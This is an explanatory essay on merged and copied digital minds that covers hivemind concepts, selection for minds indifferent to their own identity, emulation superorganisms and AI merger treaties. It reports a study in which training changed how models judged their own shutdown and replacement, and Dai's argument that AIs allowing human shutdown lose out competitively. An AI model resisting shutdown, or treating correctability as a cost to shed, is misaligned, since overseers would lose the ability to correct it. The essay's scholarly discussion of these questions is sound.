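# Merged minds and the value of separate persons

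## What does it mean for minds to merge?

Two or more minds merge when they are joined so that they share memory, goals or experience directly, without first putting anything into words. Some authors call this fusion or coalescence. If it goes so far that nobody could tell the original minds apart, the result is a single merged mind. No one has merged the minds of two people. The possibility matters most for digital minds, which run as software, because software is much easier to connect, copy and edit than brain tissue.

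A digital mind could be an artificial system or an emulation, which engineers would make by copying the working structure of a particular human brain. Whether either would be conscious is an open question, and calling it a mind does not settle it. Copying a digital mind means starting a second one with the same memories and character as the first. The two then diverge unless something connects them. Copying also exposes digital minds to selection, in which traits spread when the minds that have them gain more copies or resources than others. If readiness to merge were such a trait, merged minds could become common even though few people like the idea at first.

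Many people strongly dislike the idea of minds merging. Moral thinking in Western liberal societies mostly treats separate persons as the things that matter. They have rights, they are entitled to keep secrets, and a loss to one of them is not made good simply because somebody else gains more (philosophers call this last claim the separateness of persons). These values might survive idealised reflection, meaning that people would still hold them after thinking longer, with full information and fewer errors. They might instead look parochial, meaning that people hold them only because of a local circumstance, that each human brain has so far had one mind, and would drop them on seeing this.

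The idea of a joint mind is much older than computers. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, trace the idea of the state as a single agent to Plato, who likened the ideal city to a mind, and to Hobbes. Olaf Stapledon wrote about telepathic group minds in his novels of the 1930s. In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that people might learn to use a link between their brains like the one between the halves of a single brain, and would then understand each other "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published scenarios for moving a human mind into a machine, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity brought the merging of selves into speculation about superhuman intelligence. Even so, Sotala and Valpola (2012) found little serious discussion of whether any of this was possible, and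 wrote *Coalescing Minds* to supply some.

### Two scales of unity

People use the word "hivemind" for very different things, from a busy online forum to the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs everyone it meets. Danaher and Petersen give it a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a hivemind exists wherever individual agents together form another agent with some moral significance. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, which means that nobody could recover them as separate beings and that they have no moral value of their own. They doubt that a sharp line divides the two senses, and treat the difference as one of degree.

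The narrow sense combines two claims. One is a factual claim about how the collective works, specifically whether anyone could recover a member from it. The other is a moral judgment about whether that member still counts. They are worth keeping separate because a reader could accept the factual claim and dispute the moral judgment.

Danaher and Petersen then measure integration along two scales. Their "rational unity" is unity of agency, in which the group has one set of beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberations, and so acts as a single rational agent. "Phenomenological unity" is unity of experience, in which the members in some sense see, hear or feel the same thing. Either kind of unity can be slight or nearly complete, depending on how long the members stay in the unified state and how much they share while in it.

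"In some sense" can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, two people at the same concert hear the same thing because their experiences are alike, even though there are two experiences. On the stricter reading, there is only one field of consciousness, and the whole system experiences everything in it. Danaher and Petersen draw some of their evidence from experiments that trick people into feeling a touch on a rubber hand, or into feeling what happens to a virtual body. Those experiments show how readily a brain can revise its sense of where its body is. At best, they suggest a way to give two people matching experiences, rather than a single shared one.

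A long-married couple scores fairly high on agency. The partners share plans and many beliefs, and Danaher and Petersen think such pairs can often sustain joint agency for long periods. Their quarrels don't rule this out, since a single person can also have conflicting intentions and remain one agent. On the strict scale of experience, the couple scores close to zero because neither partner feels the other's toothache.

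A firm is also an agent of sorts, and it can pursue a goal that few of its employees care about. Its unity is usually weaker than the couple's, and Danaher and Petersen call the unity of larger groups tenuous and temporary. Most people would say a firm has no unified experience, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Danaher and Petersen take this to imply that nearly everyone already belongs to a hivemind with unified experience. That doesn't seem to follow, because a conscious nation could be an additional mind while its citizens' experiences stayed as separate as before.

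In the literature on digital minds, a superorganism is a group of separate minds, usually copies of one another, each ready to sacrifice itself for shared aims. It is near the top of the agency scale and at the bottom of the experience scale. A thousand copies of one emulation may all look at the same grey office and feel the same boredom, but each has its own experience of it. A fully merged mind is at the top of both scales.

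The remaining combination, with much shared experience and little shared agency, is hard to illustrate. Danaher and Petersen mention conjoined twins as an edge case, because shared limbs and bodily functions may give a pair some unity of experience. But Chang and Eng Bunker, conjoined twins who lived in the nineteenth century, seem to have had very different personalities.

### A split brain in reverse

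The two hemispheres of an ordinary human brain are large systems that work as one. The corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres, joins them, and Sotala and Valpola put the number of fibres at 200 to 250 million. Surgeons have sometimes cut this band. Following the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, Sotala and Valpola hold that the operation leaves two conscious minds, one for each hemisphere, with separate knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. They propose that joining two brains with enough fibres should do the reverse and make two minds one, with a single conscious process that has access to what both brains know.

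"Enough" connections probably means at least millions, and perhaps as many as the corpus callosum has. When Sotala and Valpola wrote, a leading example of a brain implant was an array of 96 electrodes that let a person move a robotic hand by thought. A million is about ten thousand times as many. They think scaling up and improving existing techniques can close the gap, which is optimistic, though they admit that they pass over many details that only experiments could settle.

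Their comparison also depends on split-brain patients having two minds. If the operation instead leaves one mind whose parts communicate badly, then the fibres were not what made it one mind, and adding fibres between two strangers need not make them one mind.

They think connections would suffice because of a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex receives its own input, which may support several rival interpretations. The areas send signals sideways to one another, and the interpretation with the most support from other areas wins. Because this happens all over the cortex at once, the areas tend to settle on the same object or event, and a single focus of attention emerges. On this account, two brains with enough sideways connections between them would settle on a single focus in the same way.

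A mind that arose this way would know a great deal but could attend to only one thing at a time. Separate trains of thought in the same tissue would interfere with each other, partly by inhibiting nearby cells. To support several streams of attention in one mind, Sotala and Valpola propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works by the same rules as the cortex. It would keep the streams from disturbing one another while letting them all use and update the same connection strengths, so that each could recall what the others had learned.

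The two designs differ more than the word "merging" suggests. With one stream, the result resembles one person with two people's knowledge, while with several streams, there are several thinkers who share one memory. It is not obvious that the second design has a single field of consciousness, even though its thinkers share all their knowledge.

The exocortex would also change how a merger comes about. A person would first grow into the device alone, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years, since brain and device must learn to interpret each other's signals. Two people with such devices could then connect them, perhaps through a standard interface. As the natural brain aged, its functions could move to the device until the person existed only there. Sotala and Valpola cite the flexibility of the cortex as support. People can learn to see, to a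 limited extent, through a display that presses patterns onto the tongue, and rats with electrodes in both the motor and the visual cortex have learned to adjust the motor cortex's output using feedback to the visual cortex. These findings are decent evidence that a brain can use an unfamiliar input, but much weaker evidence that it could take in another person.

Most of the biology is irrelevant to merging emulated brains. If one computer runs two of them, a connection from a neuron in one to a neuron in the other may be essentially the same as a connection within either. Merging them becomes a problem in computer science, though the combined mind might not stay sane.

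### Albert and Bob

Sotala and Valpola call their imaginary pair Albert and Bob. Suppose both are emulations on one computer and grow closer in stages.

At first they exchange messages, and even a direct link between brains may do no more than this. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, in which three people played a game similar to Tetris. Two of them could see the screen, and a computer read from their brain signals whether they wanted to rotate the falling block. Magnetic stimulation at the back of the third player's head passed on their decisions, and that player, who could not see the screen, had to choose. The first two then saw the choice and could send a correction. Only a yes or a no passed between the brains, but the experiment still fits the paper's definition of a collective mind, which covers any network of individuals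 who sense, think or decide together in real time. Lyreskog and colleagues distinguish interfaces through which people merely collaborate from more intimate ones that would create a new joint entity, and they allow that current technology may only connect minds. So far, only what Albert sent has stopped being separate, and he can leave by disconnecting.

Next they share memories. Bob can now recall Albert's childhood and use Albert's expertise without any lessons. Their knowledge is no longer separate, but each still has his own thoughts and desires. Whether they can go back depends on how the sharing works. If Bob reaches Albert's memories through a link, cutting the link takes away whatever Bob has not already absorbed. If someone has copied the memories into Bob, they stay. An operator could restore a version of Bob saved before the copying, but that Bob would remember nothing that had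 happened to him since.

Then they share goals. Each now wants what the other wants and weighs it in the same way, so they have two streams of thought and one set of plans. On the agency scale they are nearly merged, and they look like a superorganism with two members. This makes the merger harder to reverse. A technician might have a record of Albert's old goals, but neither member of the pair wants them back unless restoring them would serve the shared goals. Reversal is easier when the goals match only in outline. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism and find, after further study, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Those two may well wish to split.

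Last, they share experience. The connections are now dense enough for attention to settle across both emulated brains at once, and the two fields of consciousness have become one. Sotala and Valpola name the result Albob. Albob remembers doing what Albert did and what Bob did, and may well feel like both of them. Whether either man has survived is a further question.

Whether Albob could be separated again depends on how the minds were merged. If two biological brains were joined by a cable, Sotala and Valpola think that cutting it might restore two minds similar to the original ones, since each brain still has its own tissue. A shared exocortex, or a pair of emulations that have pooled their memories, has no such place to cut. An engineer could run two copies of Albob, or delete memories from one copy until it resembled Albert, but that would be closer to building a new Albert than to recovering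 the old one. This is roughly the point at which the members become unrecoverable in Danaher and Petersen's narrow sense.

This order is not necessary. Two minds could feel each other's pain while pursuing opposite goals, and copies of one mind would start with shared goals.

### How many minds is a swarm of copies?

Albert and Bob clearly started out as two minds, but people disagree about how many minds there are to begin with in the AI systems already in use.

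In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' systems, and the police later want to know which AI used a defence contractor's network without permission. The copies might be one agent, since they began identical, or many, since each had its own task and memory.

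For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes. Only a penalty on both will work, so the law has to treat them as one agent, even though they still have two bodies.

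This method counts only agents, and Arbel and colleagues expressly set consciousness aside. A court could therefore treat a swarm as one agent even if it contained seventeen subjects capable of suffering, or none. The method is also hard to apply, because two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet reliably read goals from a system's inner workings.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which part of a language model's operation would be the mind, if there is one. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive turns of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread. Beckmann and Butlin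 defend a similar view, in which the candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation. If a company switches models partway through a conversation, Chalmers holds that one entity persists, while Beckmann and Butlin count two minds in succession.

Their argument rests on how these models produce text. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the model retrieves information it computed at earlier positions in the text. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model that is small by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate channels feeding the prediction made at the 101st token: 8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions. These channels run only within a single conversation, and they can carry something like an intention. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line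 began, and it steered the words that led up to the rhyme.

Training leaves a model with a few stable characters, such as the helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that the mind is the machinery behind such a character. This gives a very different count, because one assistant would be present on every server that runs the model. The main objection is that the assistant's many instances share no memories, do not pass beliefs or intentions to each other, and can hold beliefs that contradict each other's. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a mind with many branches may be no stranger than a person who believes different things at different times. They do not choose between the views. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, complain that much of the literature presupposes an answer to the question of identity without a framework for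 counting, and propose four levels at which to count.

What counts as merging therefore depends on what we already count as one mind. If each conversation is a mind, then pooling the memories of two conversations is a step towards a merger. If the assistant is one mind across all its servers, pooling them only improves communication within that mind. Either way, the copies go through Albert and Bob's steps in a different order, since they start with the same dispositions but no memories of each other's work.

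Asking the models does not help much. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open models about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1 per cent of answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Versions trained to identify with their weights (the numbers that training sets), their goal or their preferences said yes in 70, 80 and 83 per cent of answers respectively, while versions trained to identify with a single running process never did. The definitions in the training dialogues already implied these answers, which partly explains them. But the training also changed how models responded to a proposal to shut them down and give their work to a substitute, although the dialogues contained no preferences or decisions. Models that identified with their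 weights approved 74 per cent of the time when the substitute was identical and 18 per cent when it was unrelated, compared with 47 and 58 per cent for the untrained models. If 1,200 short dialogues can change the answers this much, a model's answer about whether its copy is itself is weak evidence about how many minds there are.

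## Why might competition favour minds that merge?

If merged minds earned more than separate ones and spent the money on copying themselves, they would eventually hold most resources, whatever anyone else thought of them. Whether this would happen depends on what minds gain by merging and whether they could get the same gains more cheaply while staying separate.

### What two minds gain by joining

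Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who merges with a physicist. Suppose an idea in economics is connected with one in physics, and only a person who knew both subjects deeply would notice. The two could find the connection by talking, but one would have to explain his side at length, and neither has a reason to start, because neither knows which part of his knowledge the other needs. If each has a thousand ideas, there are a million pairs to compare, which at a minute per pair would take almost two years of talking day and night. In a merged mind, one idea could call up the other, as happens in anyone's memory.

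People who have trained in both subjects already have this advantage, and language models have it to some extent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that even the small model Llama-7B contains more information about particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. He expects future models to share most facts and to specialise in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which seem to take much more space to store. Artificial minds would therefore gain more from pooling what each had learned on the job than from pooling what they had read.

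Merging could also stop free-riding. Suppose ten minds share a project, and a mind that works for an hour loses 3 units of value but produces 10, which all ten divide equally. The worker gets 1 unit back and ends up 2 units worse off, although the group as a whole gains 7. Each mind does best by leaving the work to the other nine, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Sotala and Valpola suggest that merging would bring individual and collective desires into line. A mind that cares about all 10 units as if they were its own will do the work. The ten minds only need to share goals for this, and can keep their memories and experiences private.

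Two minds with different goals can agree to help each other, but either might take the help and give nothing back. Sotala and Valpola point out that after a merger neither can betray the deal, because neither still exists as a separate party. A contract can only discourage betrayal, and only where a court has the power to punish it. Security against betrayal is probably the advantage of merging that is hardest to get any other way. It would matter most to minds so powerful that no court could punish them.

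Avoiding duplicated work is a weaker reason to merge. People in groups often don't know what the others are doing, so two of them do the same job while another job is left undone. Minds with a shared memory would always know what the others were doing, but separate minds could mostly keep track by keeping a good list of tasks.

Sotala and Valpola also suggest that a mind might copy itself and merge with the copy to think about several things at once. People following a basketball often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game, and a mind with two streams of attention might notice both. Two separate copies could watch the ball and the gorilla just as well, but they would not share the memory.

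### Superorganisms

The best-known argument that competition would wear away individuality is about emulations that stay separate. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that an unregulated market would favour superorganisms of self-sacrificing emulations.

Part of their advantage comes from never being tired. People work far better when fresh than on average, and they do nothing useful while asleep. An operator could save an emulation at its best and start a copy from that save whenever a short job came up. When the copy finished, the operator would delete it and give its computing power to a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the operator could let one copy learn what the job required, save it, and start further copies from that new save.

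The operator could also run experiments that nobody could run on people. She could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. She could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, which would usually damage the emulation but occasionally improve it. These improvements accumulate, whereas starting from a fresh copy raises output only once. Some might work only on the emulation for which they were developed, which would widen the lead of any family of copies that started early.

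All of this means deleting enormous numbers of emulations, and most people in their position would try to escape. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. Some believe they survive wherever their psychology continues, so losing a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others would die for a cause, and a soldier who would give her life for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take over her projects. Whoever chose people to emulate would look for views like these as well as talent, and could later strengthen them with the same educational experiments.

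Copying also makes workers trustworthy. All copies from one save start with the same loyalties, and testers could identify these by putting some copies through staged temptations and inspecting the software as it runs. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members would agree to be deleted before that happened. The group would then have as many workers as it liked, all wanting the same thing, and they could cooperate where no law could force them to. For example, an improved emulation that copied itself without limit would soon drive down its own wages. Members of a superorganism could limit their copying and keep profits high without patents.

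In Shulman's account, competition then eliminates emulations that are even slightly less productive. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody can make money by running another copy. The extra copies push wages down and rents up until an emulation earns just enough to keep running. Suppose wages and rents settle at 100 units a day. A family of copies that produces 3 per cent more can bid up to 103 for the same hardware, and an emulation that still produces 100 can no longer pay its rent and stops running.

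A government could ban these practices, but a ban would put it at a disadvantage against rival governments. Shulman takes seriously the possibility that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks. If two countries' economies start out the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the faster one is 32 times as large as the other after 100 weeks. The slower country might drop its ban to keep up, or the faster one might impose its own values, by force if necessary.

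A superorganism would also be harder to deter. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacking side, self-concerned individuals on that side would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built new hardware, and for its members the losses would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. Shulman allows one exception, a singleton, which is a form of global governance strong enough to control the competition.

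If copying is cheap and competition this intense, workers who want the same thing and don't mind being replaced should have an advantage. The economist Robin Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values cost more and matter less than this argument requires. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, made the same case for any software that could replace human workers, not only emulated human brains, and compared the outcome to social insects and multicellular life.

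None of this requires merging, however. The members stay separate, and the method works by discarding most of their experiences. A copy's memory of its job disappears with it, so the next copy is as fresh and loyal as the last. A merged mind would keep those memories and any change in values that came with them, so an employer who mainly wanted predictable workers might forbid merging.

### Minds that don't mind losing themselves

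Sotala and Valpola's argument is directly about merging, and it depends on copies inheriting preferences. In rich countries, the preferences that make people wealthy don't spread much, because wealth has little to do with how many children people have. A top lawyer may have none while someone on the minimum wage has three, and any children the lawyer had might not share her ambition. But an emulation that earns well can rent more hardware and copy itself, or an employer might pay for the right to copy it, and the copies inherit all of its preferences. If the best worker in some field is a tenth of a per cent better than the next best, and agrees to unlimited copying, every employer might choose the best one, which could end up with many millions of times more copies than the next best.

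Suppose that some emulations care about remaining the particular person they are and refuse to merge, while others don't care. If merging gives an advantage, the indifferent ones will benefit from it, make more copies of themselves and pass on their indifference. Sotala and Valpola call these emulations "coalescence-ready" and think they might come to dominate, so that a large part of humanity would no longer mind losing its separate identities. This could happen without anyone being persuaded, because the people who cared would become a smaller and smaller share of the population.

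Sotala and Valpola compare merged minds to bacteria, which commonly pass genes to one another. A bacterium has no use for a strict genetic identity, and trying to preserve one could harm it by keeping out useful genes. Merged minds might likewise absorb any memories that could conceivably help them. They might eventually all acquire nearly the same knowledge through trade or theft, and differ only in their ultimate goals. It would then make more sense to ask how much each goal controlled than how many individuals there were.

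The comparison with bacteria fits trading memories better than full merging, since bacteria that swap genes remain separate cells. It is hard to isolate the effect of merging in this argument, because a mind that doesn't care about its identity is also readier to accept copying and deletion. The market Shulman describes would therefore reward that indifference even if no minds merged.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

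A trait's odds in a population are the share that has it divided by the share that lacks it. If the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s in each round of competition, they grow by a factor of (1 + s)^t over t rounds. For a trait that starts at one in a million to reach half the population, its odds must grow about a millionfold, which takes about ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s) rounds.

| Advantage per round (s) | Rounds to reach half | If a round takes two weeks | If a round takes 25 years |
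|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 13,800 | about 530 years | about 346,000 years |
| 0.01 | about 1,390 | about 53 years | about 34,700 years |
| 0.1 | about 145 | under 6 years | about 3,600 years |

A human generation is roughly twenty-five years. In an economy as fast as the one Shulman considers, a digital mind might earn enough to copy itself in two weeks, though that figure is only a guess. If minds could copy themselves that often, an advantage far too small to matter over a lifetime at the human pace could decide who owns most of the world in the same period.

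The early stages would be easy to miss, because with an advantage of 0.01 the type spends about 930 of its 1,390 rounds below 1 per cent of the population. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, and it leaves out luck, which can easily wipe out a type with only a few members.

It is more useful to measure the resources each type holds than to count minds. Counting would make willingness to merge look like a way of dying out, because ten minds that merge become one. Suppose ten minds have 10 units each and would grow by 5 per cent in a round if they stayed apart, to 105 units in all. If they merge and the new mind reaches 106.05 units, it has done 1 per cent better than they would have, which is the 0.01 in the table. If it reaches only 104, selection works against merging, even though the merged mind holds about ten times as much as any of its neighbours.

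A mind made from n minds must therefore have more left after costs than the n would have had apart. It could do this by earning more or by spending less. If ten minds each store the same knowledge, they might need less hardware as one, so the merged mind could earn slightly less than the ten and still have more left.

### Merging as a treaty

Besides the gains from working together, rivals could gain by not fighting. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) set out this idea in a message to a mailing list, *trade or merge?*, which began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because the managers and staff of a larger company have aims of their own.

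Dai thought that two AIs could merge without the second set of costs. They would build a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of both their goals, and give it all their information and property. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed goals. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. On this reasoning, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

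Suppose minds A and B both want the same 100 units of computing power. If they fight, they destroy 20 units and end up with 40 each. If they merge under such a treaty, the new mind has all 100 and can spend 50 on each set of goals, 10 more than each side would get by fighting. If A were stronger and a fight would leave A with 60 and B with 20, A would refuse an even split. But they could divide the 20 saved units equally, which would give 70 to A's goals and 30 to B's. Merging can also prevent losses where there would be no war, because arms races use up resources even when nobody fights, as Bostrom notes in *What is a Singleton?* (2006).

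Dai's weighted average doesn't always produce a split like this. If the new mind spends x units on A's goals and gives them a weight of w, it chooses x to maximise

w · U_A(x) + (1 − w) · U_B(100 − x),

where U_A and U_B measure how well each set of goals is served. If each doubling of resources is worth the same amount to either side, so that both measures are logarithms, the best choice is x = 100w. A weight of 0.7 then gives A's goals 70 units and B's 30, as agreed. But if every extra unit is worth exactly as much as the one before, the new mind does best by spending everything on the side with the larger weight, and B gets nothing for its 0.3. Minds with goals like that would have to write the shares into the new mind's goals, or hold a lottery in which A had a 70 per cent chance of getting everything.

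Some goals are much easier to combine than others. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might readily merge with one devoted to Sweden's, because the countries are neighbours and the same policies often help both. Suppose the merged mind spends 40 of the 100 units on things that benefit both countries, such as a shared power grid, and divides the rest equally. Each country then gets 70 units' worth of help. A merger with a mind devoted to Uganda might offer no such overlap, and each side would get only 50. That is still better than 40 from a fight, but it leaves less room for error in the bargaining.

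Modest goals also combine well. Sotala and Valpola expect a mind that wants only to copy itself to beat one that has to protect a particular landmark, since protecting the landmark limits what its guardian can do. But if that protection takes 5 units, the copier could merge with the guardian and keep 95, far more than the 40 it could expect from a fight between equals. The merged mind would still protect the landmark as a small part of its goals. It would then grow more slowly than a copier that had never made such a promise, so such a copier might eventually outcompete it.

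Two minds with directly opposed goals gain nothing by merging. If one wants a statue to stand and the other wants it gone, and neither cares about anything else, the resources they save by not fighting are useless to both.

The treaty also does not require merging experiences. Dai's third AI inherits its makers' goals, information and property, but it could do so without having felt what either of them felt. Dai suggested that minds unable to merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goals, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so. They would then resemble one of Shulman's superorganisms. Dai noted that this process might stop when two groups were left, because no one would remain to act as the third party.

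Shulman proposed a way for two distrustful states to enforce an agreement while staying separate. Teams of copies loyal to each side would inspect both territories together. They could send only short, public messages, and operators would regularly return them to a saved state, so that they could not pass on military secrets. This could take more or less work than merging, depending on how much inspection the agreement needs. The teams would have to keep working for as long as the agreement lasted, whereas Dai's new AI needs checking only once.

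If merging takes fewer resources than the alternatives, minds that cannot merge will be at a disadvantage. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) treats the ability to merge as part of an AI's competitiveness. For example, an AI built to let a human shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that lacked this feature, because the merged AI would have to either have the feature or lack it. The makers of the AI with this safeguard would then lose deals because of it.

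### Firms with one mind

Companies already gain from size because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might mislead or misunderstand each other, and a thousand form 499,500. At some point the cost of coordination cancels out the gains from size, which is partly why companies don't grow forever.

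Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, would remove much of this limit. If every worker were an AI with the same aims as the chief executive, the company would no longer lose money to conflicting aims among its staff. Nobody would have to monitor workers for slacking, and managers would have no reason to hide bad news. Such a company could grow much larger, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy. A country that saw this coming might nationalise its industries, put them all under one AGI, and outcompete countries that refused.

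The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised doubts in the comments. When he worked in large companies, he had no wish to work against the company's plan, but he found it too big and complicated to understand. Loyal workers would have the same difficulty. Dai answered that divisions could run much like independent firms, with the centre stepping in only where coordination clearly helped. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims harm companies more than the other problems do, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

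Shah also asked what countries compete for, since a country with an inefficient economy doesn't usually vanish. Dai replied that it would survive, but with a shrinking share of the world's resources and less and less say in what happened. This is gentler than the process Shulman describes, in which an emulation that falls behind can't afford to run. It is still selection if success is measured by resources held, but people in the slower country have much more time to decide whether they mind the decline.

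Dai thought AGI would suit this kind of growth better than emulations would. The argument, like Shulman's, is about shared goals. A company that hired the best emulation for each job would end up with many people with different values, while copies of one AGI could probably specialise and stay loyal.

Sharing memories becomes relevant once the copies start learning. *AGIs as collectives* observes that anyone who trains an AGI will want to run many copies of it, and that copies producing new knowledge would work more efficiently in contact with each other. Patel goes much further and imagines a central AI running Google, called "mega-Sundar" after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive learns about the company from filtered reports and meetings, but mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself to write software and talk to customers, then reabsorb everything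 they had learned. It might do so through written summaries, by exchanging the patterns of activity inside the models, or by editing its own weights. Patel expects the boundary between the copies to blur.

This comes much closer to merging than a superorganism does. Shulman's operator deletes a worker at the end of the day to keep its values from drifting, and loses what it learned. Patel's company keeps the learning, but Patel says little about whether the values would drift too. If learning and drift are both large, a company would have to choose between knowledgeable workers and predictable ones. It might be best to absorb skills and leave goals unchanged, but Sotala and Valpola list as an open question whether memories can be transferred without values.

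Patel puts the chance that firms will work roughly as he describes at 25 per cent. In a footnote, he also questions whether minds should share their thoughts directly. Having to put a thought into a few words or symbols forces the thinker to compress it, which can produce insight. Two minds that skipped this step might understand less of what they exchanged, even if they exchanged more information.

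He also doubts that one firm would inevitably take over the economy. According to the economist Ronald Coase, companies exist because some things cost less to organise inside a firm than to buy on the market, so firms should grow as their internal costs fall. But a company relies on profits and losses to learn whether its plans are good. One that grew too large could pursue its internal targets efficiently while losing track of what customers wanted.

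Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence will grow like a city rather than gather into a single mind. In their view, language, writing and bureaucracy made people more capable by connecting them in new ways, and AI will do the same. Part of their evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that work through problems in writing before answering. On hard problems, these models simulate debates between several points of view, and Evans and colleagues report that the debates help explain the models' accuracy. The debates appear even when training rewards only correct answers.

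The finding suggests that disagreement helps reasoning, but not that it has to be between separate minds, because these debates took place inside single models. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that split into copies to work on parts of a problem, then combine the results. Patel's central AI does much the same with its specialised copies. If competition rewards that ability, the most successful minds may be ones that divide and rejoin many times a day.

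## What would limit merging?

A mind can divide and rejoin only if what its copies learn separately can be combined. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that once copies of an emulation have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine them into one mind with all their adaptations. Most of his reply is about superorganisms, whose members stay separate, but it largely applies to merged minds too, because both need many minds, or many parts of one mind, to keep wanting the same things.

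### Hanson's objections

Hanson's main evidence is a pattern in biology and human organisations. The parts of one animal's brain share aims more fully than the members of its family do, and the members of a firm share them more fully than the citizens of a nation. Groups that win often enforce considerable loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less on a large one. Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but he is less sure how far those gains depend on shared values, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

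Hanson also questioned how easily a large system could keep the same values throughout. On his reading, Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, so storing the same file in every part of the system would take no more space than storing a different one in each. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. Suppose a company sends one copy of an emulation to negotiate with suppliers and another to run a warehouse. After a year, the negotiator may care more about keeping her word to the suppliers, and the warehouse copy may care more about staff safety. Each attitude probably helps the copy do its job, so removing it would do some damage. To keep the two copies in agreement, the company would have to detect every such change, decide which ones were harmful and reverse those. Hanson thought this might be quite expensive.

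Shulman's operator avoids the problem by deleting copies after a short time and starting again from one saved version. Hanson objected that a group with only one version would innovate much less. The best copy on average may also be much worse than a specialist at each job. If an accountant scores 100 at accounts and 40 at design, and a designer scores the reverse, the best all-rounder might score 75 at both. A group that ran only the all-rounder would produce a quarter less in each job than a group that used specialists.

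Shulman also suggested testing emulations for loyalty. Hanson replied that genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to loyal teams, so making human minds more loyal would probably impair something else, such as mental agility. This objection seems weaker than his others, because evolution was limited to minds that grew in bodies and had children, while engineers who edit software could try many other kinds.

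Finally, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have often outcompeted them, all without sharing values. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life before it was created, including that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Selection would favour emulations that accept such terms peacefully, but this takes much less than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would add little to the cost.

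Hanson concluded that emulations might organise on a somewhat larger scale than people do now, but he saw no reason for one unit to include a whole civilisation. He later added that training would have some efficient scale, at which copies of one intensely trained emulation did all the work in some range of jobs. Those copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better.

### How much larger?

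The answer depends on how the cost of keeping minds in agreement grows with their number. Suppose a mind working alone produces 100 units, and each doubling in the size of a merger adds 5 units per original mind. Suppose also that the merged mind must check every part against every other part, at a cost to each part of 0.1 units for every part there is. With n original minds, output per mind is then

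100 + 5 log₂(n) − 0.1n.

This comes to 123.6 units for 64 minds, 122.2 for 128 and only 47.6 for 1,024. Merging stops bringing gains at around 70 minds, and halving the overhead of the checks only doubles that number.

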